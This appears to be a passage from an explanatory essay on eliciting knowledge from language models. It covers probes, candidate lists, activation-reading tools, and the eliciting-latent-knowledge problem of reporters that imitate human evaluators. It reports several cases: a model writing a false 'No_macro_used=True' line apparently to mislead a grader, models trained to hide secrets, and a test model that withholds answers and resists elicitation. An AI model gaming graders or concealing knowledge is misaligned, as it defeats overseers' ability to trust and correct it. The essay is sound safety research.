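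*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that this training changes a model's final output probabilities without reshaping how its activations represent arithmetic errors. If the same is true of facts, a truth probe might rate a right answer about equally before and after training, even if the model now gives it far more often. Researchers could check this by taking questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples, inserting the right answers, scoring them with a probe, and then training the model on other facts. If the model later learned to give the answers that the probe had ranked first, that would be good evidence that the probe had detected knowledge and not just well-formed names.

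## Can the candidates come from somewhere else?

The methods in the previous section work only if the model writes the right answer itself. Candidates can also come from a catalogue of names, from another model or a person, from a search steered by the scorer, or from a tool that turns activations into text. Any of these could give a scorer "Volvo Buses" to judge, even though Gemma 2 9B did not write it in 1,000 attempts.

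### Scoring every name on a list

A researcher with a list of manufacturers can run the model on the question followed by each name in turn, then choose the name with the highest probe score. The probe then scores every name on the list, so if the correct one is there, any error comes from a wrong name scoring higher.

Scoring a million names takes a manageable amount of compute, but scoring everyone alive does not. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With 8 billion parameters and names of five tokens, scoring a million names takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per question, provided the model processes the question only once and reuses the result. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need a little over three minutes. The same chip would need 19 days to score all 8.2 billion possible answers to a question about someone's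 spouse. P(True) takes more compute than a probe because the model has to process a further question after each name.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the compute needed to score every name. Suppose the right name outscores 99.9% of the wrong ones. On a list with a million wrong names, the remaining 0.1% is 1,000 names, so the right one ranks 1,001st. The table assumes that each wrong name independently has a 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one. The last column shows what that chance would have to be for the right name to come first 90% of the time.

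| Wrong names on the list | Average number above the right one | Chance that the right one is first | Error rate needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (months of the year) | 0.01 | 98.9% | 1 in 105 |
| 199 (capital cities) | 0.2 | 82% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | ≈ 0 | 1 in 9.5 million |

The scorer in the earlier normal-curve example ranked the right answer above a wrong one in 92% of pairwise comparisons. With a million wrong names, it would rank about 79,000 of them above the right one on average, and the right one would come first about 0.3% of the time.

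The insertion experiment doesn't show that a probe could do much better. When the inserted name of the correct spouse ranked first, it had outscored about 245 wrong answers on average. If those answers were drawn at random from a catalogue, up to 1.2% of the catalogue, or 12,000 names in a million, could still outscore the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues expected random names to be easier to reject than sampled ones, so the real number is probably lower. But a full catalogue also contains confusing names that the model never sampled, such as a novelist's ex-husband.

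A second scorer could recheck the best 1,001 names. If it also made errors on 0.1% of wrong names, independently of the first, only about one wrong name would remain above the right one. But two scorers that read the same model probably share many of their errors, so the second would help less.

Some names may also score well whatever the question is. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) controlled for this with Gopher, a DeepMind language model, by picking the answer option with the highest likelihood without the question. For a catalogue, a researcher could score each name after the real question and after a neutral one, then rank the names by the difference. This would lower the rank of famous companies that score well after any question, but it wouldn't remove "BMW", which has a real connection to the B58.

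Lists work well for small closed sets of answers, such as months, blood groups or exam options. The list always contains the right answer, and even a moderately accurate scorer can rank a few candidates. Llama 3.3 70B never sampled the right option on 19% of GPQA science questions, and scoring all four options would have included it among the candidates each time. The scorer would have to use something other than likelihood, which already reflects the model's bias toward wrong options.

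#### Guessing the most common answers

A list can also be a baseline for judging how much repeated sampling achieves. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that coverage grows with more samples partly because the right answers in common benchmarks come from a fairly small set. They built a baseline that ignores the question and guesses answers from most to least common in the training set, and tested it on MATH and on EntityQuestions, the dataset Gekhman and colleagues drew their questions from.

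Yona and colleagues report that the baseline had higher coverage than repeated sampling for some models and could match sampling with far fewer attempts. A correct answer somewhere in a large candidate set is therefore weak evidence that the model knew it. For example, if 100 record labels accounted for 60% of the right answers in a dataset, a list of those labels would reach 60% coverage without a model.

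That supports Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion that some of the correct answers in their 1,000 samples were lucky guesses. It doesn't weaken their evidence about answers the model never sampled, except by raising the question of why common answers were missing. The list of common answers would also help least where the right answer is unusual. It would rarely include the right spouse, because few people are the answer to more than one such question, but it would be useful for record labels, which recur more often.

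### Other models and people as proposers

Another model may easily produce a name that the first one almost never gives. If two models each had 44% coverage, their combined samples would cover 69% of questions (1 − 0.56²) if their failures were independent, but the second model would add nothing if both failed on the same questions. Facts that are rare in one model's training text are probably rare in the other's too, so the real gain should fall between these extremes. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found some room for gains, as their two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, each answered hundreds of trivia questions that the other got wrong.

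*The One-Word Census* (2026) provides a way to measure how much models' proposals overlap. It tests 105 models on 96 prompts that ask for a one-word example of, say, a painter, a desert or a car brand, with up to eight samples per model. Its measures include the novel rate, which is the share of a model's answers that no other model gave, and a score in bits for how unlikely a model's answers are among all the other models' answers. Each extra bit halves that likelihood.

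A model with a high novel rate could supply new candidates, but this test doesn't show whether they would be accurate, because "name a painter" has no single right answer. Novel rates may also differ between models sampled at a nominal temperature of 1 simply because providers don't all apply the temperature a user requests, as *The One-Word Census* notes. Choosing a proposer for factual questions would require measuring each model's coverage on the questions where the first model has no correct samples.

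A person can also propose answers. A historian who suspects that one of three people designed a library only needs the probe to score each name. The selection effect then depends on which names the historian thinks of. In the Ellerby example, nobody would test "Ruth Calder" without some reason to think of her.

#### Unfamiliar candidates

A scorer may be less reliable on answers that its own model would not have written, because a probe's weights depend on the activations in its training data. Suppose one direction in activation space reflects whether an answer includes a company's legal form, such as "GmbH", and no training answer included one. The probe would then have had no evidence about how to weight that direction. If a second model always includes the legal form, all its candidates could get a bonus or a penalty unrelated to truth.

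In the normal-curve example, the first model's right answer has a 92% chance of outscoring a wrong answer from the second model. If the scorer gave the second model's answers a bonus of one standard deviation, that chance would fall to 76%. If the second model supplied the right answer instead, the same bonus would make the scorer look better at recognising facts than it is. Measuring false alarms separately for each proposer would reveal such a bias. Training the probe on answers from several models should reduce it, although a new proposer could still differ from all of them.

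When a second model proposes the candidates, a correct result may reflect that model's knowledge rather than the first's. If the second model usually gives the right answer, there is little reason to use the first to judge it. Combining them is most useful when the second model can only guess and the first can identify the correct guess. To show that the first model contributed knowledge, one would have to compare it with a scorer that reads only the second model, using the same candidates.

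### Searching for the highest score

Instead of waiting for someone to propose a name, a system could search for the text with the highest score. In guided decoding, the system adjusts the probability of each continuation according to how well the scorer rates it. In the ideal version, this changes the probability of an answer to

P′(a|q) ∝ P(a|q) × e^(β × S(q, a))

where β sets the strength of the search. At β = 0 the model samples as usual. As β grows, the original probability matters less and the output approaches whatever text the scorer rates highest.

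A search strong enough to find a rare right answer is also strong enough to find much rarer text that the probe wrongly scores highly. In the bus question, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "BMW" at 0.024, and "BMW" had a likelihood of 0.761. If the likelihood of "Volvo Buses" were one in 100,000, then with β = 30 its weight in the formula would be about 11 and that of "BMW" about 1.6, so the search would make the right answer the more probable of the two. But if a flaw in the probe gave a score of 0.9 to some meaningless text with a likelihood of one in a billion, that text would have a weight of about 530.

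Such texts are likely to exist because a probe learns from a tiny sample of possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge covers only plausible answers, and they note that a scorer could in theory rate a string such as "#%" above the right one. They consider this unlikely with a reasonable scorer. That is probably true of strings chosen without regard to the scorer, but an optimiser searches specifically for the exceptions. In the normal-curve example, the best of 1,000 wrong answers scores about 3.2 on average, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion 6.1, while the right answer's average stays at 2. The right answer's chance of scoring highest falls from 12% to 0.3% and then to about 0.003%.

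Another problem with guided decoding is that it has to score unfinished answers. There is no reason to expect a probe trained at the end of complete names to give a useful score after "Vol", which could become "Volvo", "Volkswagen" or something else.

Even picking from ordinary samples can exploit a scorer's errors. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier chose less accurately once it had more than about 400 solutions to compare. More recently, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one model to describe an activation in words and rewarded it when a second model could reconstruct the activation from the description. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. Starting from a model that already wrote coherent summaries prevented this,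 but writing quality still declined steadily during training. The share of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat, so optimising the reconstruction score did little to make individual claims more accurate.

The same work describes code that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote during training. The task prohibited macros, but the script used one and included the line "No_macro_used=True". Output from the researchers' tool suggested that the model had added the line to mislead a grader. One transcript doesn't show how common this is or whether the line misled a grader, but it is an example of output that reinforcement learning could reward if a grader accepted such claims.

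A developer can limit these failures by keeping β small, penalising text to which the original model assigns low probability, or confining the search to a catalogue. The first two also make rare correct answers harder to reach, because the model assigns those low probability too. Using a catalogue brings back the false alarms that come with a long list.

### Turning activations into text

If the activations after the question contain a fact, a tool might decode it into text without anyone proposing it first. Patchscopes, from 2024, does this by placing an activation from one prompt into another and letting the same model continue the text, with no further training. *LatentQA* instead trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers.

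Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a broader mix of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers run the original model on a prompt and save the activation vectors from one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt with one placeholder token per vector, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

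h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have a similar influence. The oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text.

The training data included about a million examples in which the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions, classified text, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

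In tests, the oracles recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were absent from its input, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. An oracle given the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning could identify that the fine-tuning was about risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated. Oracles have also revealed words that researchers trained models to keep secret. These are the most encouraging results for finding answers the model doesn't propose, but recent fine-tuning may leave a clearer trace than an obscure fact from the original training.

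#### Reconstructing an activation from a description

Natural language autoencoders, the Anthropic method in the previous sub-section, need no questions with known answers. The part that writes the description, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and produces a text z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate of h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

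The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Initial training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 brings the fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by intervening in the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the descriptions mentioned a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The original description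 therefore contained information about something that influenced the next line, though the edit didn't always produce a coherent alternative.

In another case, descriptions led the team to a bug in the training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian speaker well before the reply began. The team later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

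#### Themes are easier to recover than names

The tools can invent details in their descriptions. In one test on a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. This is a serious weakness for factual questions, where the theme is already known and the name is the answer. For example, a description such as "a European vehicle manufacturer" would not distinguish Volvo from BMW.

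The training objective may contribute to this weakness. Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variance remains unexplained, and an obscure name could account for far less than that, so the verbalizer could omit the name or write a related but wrong one and lose almost no reward.

Researchers have two rough ways to judge individual claims. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and checking conclusions by independent methods. If the reconstructor is used to rate claims, the method becomes another system that proposes candidates and scores them.

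Asking an oracle a direct question introduces a different risk, because a question like *Which company made this bus?* prompts it to name a company whether or not the activation contains one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question changed their oracles' evaluation scores by up to about ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers, which the researchers found harder to spot than invented details in unprompted descriptions because the answers fitted the question.

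An oracle could give the right answer without finding it in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and use that text to answer. For the bus question, it might recover "Volvo B58" from the activation and then use its own parameters to name the manufacturer. A right answer would be evidence of what those parameters store. The oracle usually begins as a copy of the original model, so it may also share the original's preference for "BMW".

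The reading tool now proposes the candidates, so the same selection effect applies to its output. If it writes "Volvo Buses" once in 10,000 attempts, 100 descriptions will almost certainly omit it. The name may also be missing from the activation after the question, which will happen if the model links "Volvo Buses" to the B58 but not the reverse, as in the reversal experiments.

A direct test would take the questions for which Gekhman and colleagues' model produced no right answer in 1,000 samples, and run a reading tool many times on the activations at the end of each question. To check whether the activations helped, one control would give the tool activations from a different question of the same kind, and another would give it the real question in plain text. If the tool gave the right answer just as often from the plain text, it would not have revealed a fact hidden in the original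 model.

#### The tools in late 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and the company uses such tools as a basis for monitors on its deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

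A monitor that gets the theme right but the details wrong can still be useful, because a suspicious theme is enough to prompt an investigation. Finding an unknown fact requires the right detail, so a method that works for monitoring may still fail at factual recall.

The team also works on simpler readers, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to show which tokens an activation represents. It averages measurements of how small changes in an activation affect later ones. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported a version called the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, mostly discards groups that give poor readings and filters out spurious tokens. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its output consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so using it resembles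 scoring a list. A long name would show up only in pieces, and someone would still have to decide which of the highly ranked tokens answered the question.

### Measuring how much a model knows about a subject

Some probes don't need candidates because they don't try to identify an answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to estimate how much a model knows about a person or thing from its name alone. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, then averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. KEEN took a weighted sum of these averages and converted it to a number between 0 and 1, which predicted the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. For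 George Washington, Pythia 12B actually answered 67% of 12 questions correctly.

The data covered 3,472 subjects with an average of 5.3 questions each. On new subjects, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six older models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for predictions from Wikipedia page views. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for 46% of the variation between subjects. A similar probe trained on model-written biographies predicted the share of claims that were accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 for one model and up to 0.77 for another.

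When the researchers trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, its KEEN scores for those subjects also rose, while scores for others tended to fall. But KEEN gives one score per subject, whereas P(IK), the "I know" score from Kadavath and colleagues, gives one per question. A high KEEN score for the Volvo B58 would suggest that the model could answer many questions about the bus, but it would not identify the manufacturer or show whether the model could.

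Gottesman and Geva trained their probe, KEEN, on labels based on the answers the model actually produced. If a model stored many facts about a subject but almost never gave them, the label for that subject would be close to zero, as it would if the model knew nothing about it. KEEN can help a developer decide when to look facts up elsewhere, but a low score doesn't show that the model has no knowledge to recover.

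## What follows when nobody can check the answer?

Gekhman and colleagues could insert the right answer because their dataset contained it. The people who most need to know what an AI system knows may not have the right answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos would look good to people.

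Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video would look as if the diamond were safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering that produces it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the predictor to report that information.

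Christiano and colleagues consider giving the predictor a second output, which they call the reporter. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", much as a truth probe uses activations to judge a statement. People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

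Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, in which case the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people make predictable mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits those labels better.

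Penalising complicated reporters might discourage human simulation, because a human simulator has to model how people reason. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for example atom by atom, translating its representation could be even more complicated than simulating a human. None of the strategies in the 2021 report works in the worst case, though Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at roughly 50%.

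Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the argument into theorems. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, no strategy that relies only on the model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model. The second theorem doesn't show that honest models are unlikely.

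Neither theorem rules out reading knowledge from activations. But training a probe on human labels leaves the same ambiguity, because "true" and "what people believe" fit correct labels equally well.

### From missing answers to missing questions

With a yes/no question, both candidates are always present, so the selection effect moves to the question: someone has to think of asking it.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how easily people can miss the right question. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, any of which a person might think of. An attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and wrongly concludes that nobody tampered with the camera.

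An honest reporter would not have helped this observer, who would have asked about three weaknesses and been truthfully told "no" each time. If the observer picks three of the hundred weaknesses at random, even a perfect reporter reveals the attack only 3% of the time. Asking about all hundred would include the one used in the attack, but would also produce more false alarms, as scoring a long list of names does.

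A longer list also doesn't help if the attack isn't on it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand.

A broad question can cover attacks that nobody has imagined. The question "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" applies to all hundred weaknesses and to the transistor attack. An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

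When asked an open question, such as "What happened to the diamond?", the model might almost never write the true account, even if it would give that account a high score when someone else wrote it. Christiano and colleagues' definition of success covers this case, since it requires that the model not give an answer when it clearly knows that another is better. But whoever checks the model on an open question has to come up with the other answer, whereas on a yes/no question it is obvious.

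Friedl and colleagues' theorems leave out this difficulty. They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable among all possible values, and assume that models make the best possible use of their beliefs. Such a model could always produce the answer it would rate highest, so its failures come from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from poor recall.

The diamond and bus examples also differ in how we can tell what the model knows. The predictor uses its knowledge of the tampering whenever it predicts the misleading video correctly, so its success is evidence of that knowledge. If Gemma knew that Volvo Buses made the B58, that knowledge never led it to write the name in 1,000 attempts. Good predictions can therefore reveal knowledge without a reference answer, but only when the knowledge affects something people can observe.

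### Testing without a reference answer

The insertion test doesn't work for the diamond. An investigator could insert "a thief replaced the diamond with a fake" and read the probe's score, but would not know whether a high score was a success or a false alarm. The investigator can't measure coverage either, because nobody knows which samples are correct.

When nobody can check the answer, researchers test scorers on questions they can check, or plant the knowledge in the model themselves. Results on checkable questions are informative only if the scorer works about as well on questions nobody can check.

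#### Probes that choose between two given answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in activations without any human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes/no question twice, once with each answer. It first subtracts the average activation for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". The probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

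[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, corrected for bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could therefore find the right answer when a misleading prompt had changed the model's output.

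But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that reliably differs between the two versions could satisfy it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), nearly all the methods tested on a set of political statements tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even with a prompt about correctness.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes keep tracking the truth when a model has learned to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

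The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference between the untruthful baseline of 0.53 and the truthful one of 0.87. This is encouraging for ELK, which needs methods that carry over from easy questions to hard ones.

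Both studies put the candidate answers in the prompt. In the addition task, the model sees a proposed sum and the probe judges it. The results therefore show how well probes choose between given answers, but not whether the model would propose the right sum. Mallen and colleagues could test that by asking their models for the sum directly, in Bob's context, and counting how many of 1,000 samples are correct.

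#### Detecting that something is unusual

Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that might help when nobody thinks of the right question. They combined the probe outputs from all layers, learned what these normally look like on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new example was from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of 0.95. In the vault, an owner who hadn't imagined the attack could ask the usual question about the diamond and still get a warning from an unusual pattern of activations.

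Such a warning doesn't identify the problem, and it may often be false. If the scores for tampering and ordinary plans follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of tampering at an AUC of 0.95 also flags about 15% of ordinary plans. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, more than 99% of the warnings are false. The scores separated the two behaviours almost perfectly on most of the datasets where the models had clearly learned both, so the average AUC may understate how well large departures from normal behaviour can be detected.

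### Asking a model to name the problem

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared judging with proposing at OpenAI. They trained models to write summaries, to answer yes or no to whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a critique that named a flaw. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game.

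The researchers compared these abilities by using each to choose between two summaries from the model. The first method used the model's yes/no score for whether a summary had a flaw. The second used its critiques, after people had judged whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was. Choosing by the score led to better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

The models therefore seemed to detect some flaws that they did not describe. But Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a careless contributor without noticing any particular flaw. The pattern held for a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than yes/no judgements on addition and reading comprehension.

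Critiques can suggest questions that people would not have asked. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from the model. The help was substantial for 2022, but even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the flaws.

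#### Finding a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, came closer to testing open-ended discovery. They trained models to act on a secret but deny knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to name the secret using various techniques. The most effective was to write the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. The table shows how well such openings worked when the model was asked directly about its secret.

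| Secret | What the auditor already knew | Permitted guess | Result with a written opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | The model knew the user's gender | One of two options | Over 90% |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | The model followed an encoded instruction | Any text, five attempts | Over 90%, with similarity to the real instruction as the score |
| A single word | The model had a secret word | Any word, one attempt | Much less effective |

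Having the model write the user's next message worked about as well as writing the opening of the model's own message for it. Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from the model's activations, such as the tokens that a middle layer would predict. This consistently helped with the first two secrets, but less than the openings did. It worked better on ordinary requests than on direct questions, probably because the model had to use its secret to answer the requests but could refuse the questions without using it.

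No technique helped much with direct questions about the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and success improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

The gender test required little discovery, since a random guess would be right half the time. The other two tests required the auditor to propose an answer, but the kind of secret was known in advance. Writing the opening of a model's answer also probably works by getting around a trained refusal. If a model names BMW because of a misleading association, starting its answer with "The bus was made by" would probably not help.

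*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies topics that existing models censor instead of planted secrets. Some of its openings reword a question as the start of a statement, without adding information. The model then completes the statement with an answer, but an investigator has already chosen the topic.

*AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. But researchers had planted that objective, and an investigator can't assume there is one to find in an ordinary model.

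### When training determines which answers are missing

When a right answer is missing because the fact is obscure, more samples, another model or a better prompt might produce it. Burns and colleagues point to a different danger, that a model trained to write text people rate highly may learn to make errors they can't detect.

Suppose a model is asked why the camera still shows a diamond. Initially, it answers "nothing has happened" 70% of the time and "a thief left a fake" 30% of the time. The second answer is correct, but the raters see only the video and prefer the first. Ten samples would include the correct answer 97% of the time. If training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by 1,000, the probability of the correct answer falls to about 0.04% per sample, and even 100 samples would include it only about 4% of the time.

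The true answer has become rare because people would reject it, not because the model lacks the information. The missing answers will tend to be the ones people most need, since they concern the cases where people are wrong. The model's samples will also agree with one another, which could make them look reliable. A second model trained by similar raters might not supply the true answer either. Tests on questions that people can check might show no problem, because raters reward true answers to those questions.

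A group of human judges can also miss flaws if its members share blind spots. Saunders and colleagues warn that their measurements would be especially unreliable if people missed flaws "in systematic ways". If each person independently had a 27% chance of finding a planted flaw, at least one of ten people would find it 96% of the time. But if 27% of flaws were obvious to everyone and the rest to nobody, ten people would find no more flaws than one. A probe trained on these judges' labels could learn the same blind spots. Having someone else propose the missing answer then wouldn't help, because the probe would give it a low score.

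*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and indicating the quality each time. After training, the model would answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This might make it more likely to propose answers that ordinary raters would have rejected. But people can't supply examples of ideal oversight where their own judgement fails, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

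A model may also withhold answers deliberately. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents a test model that does this and resists the elicitation methods its developers tried.

### Is it enough to judge what people propose?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that it is. They focus on narrow elicitation, their term for getting clear answers to questions that already make sense to people. An overseer only needs to learn that the ordinary explanation is false, and doesn't need a full description of the tampering.

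Christiano and colleagues apply this to a video of people who look safe. The camera might be filming a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, something other than normal life explains why the video looks normal. An overseer could ask whether a person looks the same as yesterday simply because it is the same person. Calling the resemblance a coincidence would be a poor explanation, but the researchers would accept that answer from a model because it would still be a warning.

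On this view, people don't have to ask about every danger in advance. They can deal with harder questions later if AI systems keep them safe and leave them free to learn.

However, the approach only detects departures from explanations that people already have. Christiano and colleagues give the example of tiny machines in a man's brain. If the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the usual explanation, that he learned it at school, is plainly false. If they make him choose 7 when someone asks for a random number, narrow elicitation would probably not flag it, because people's only explanation for such a choice is chance. The 2021 report treats this kind of subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

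Some dangers may not correspond to any human concept. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model share the same variables and that every question names one of them. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

The case for narrow elicitation is strongest when people are reviewing a particular plan. They can ask the same broad questions every time, such as whether the diamond is in the room and whether the camera is accurate, so it matters less if they haven't imagined a method of attack. The case is weaker when people want to learn about a danger that no plan has led them to consider, because nothing prompts them to ask about it.

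A model could generate questions as well as answers, and the critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment in effect served this purpose. Generated questions would help fill gaps in people's own lists, but they would also be samples from the model, so a question it almost never generates would usually go unasked.
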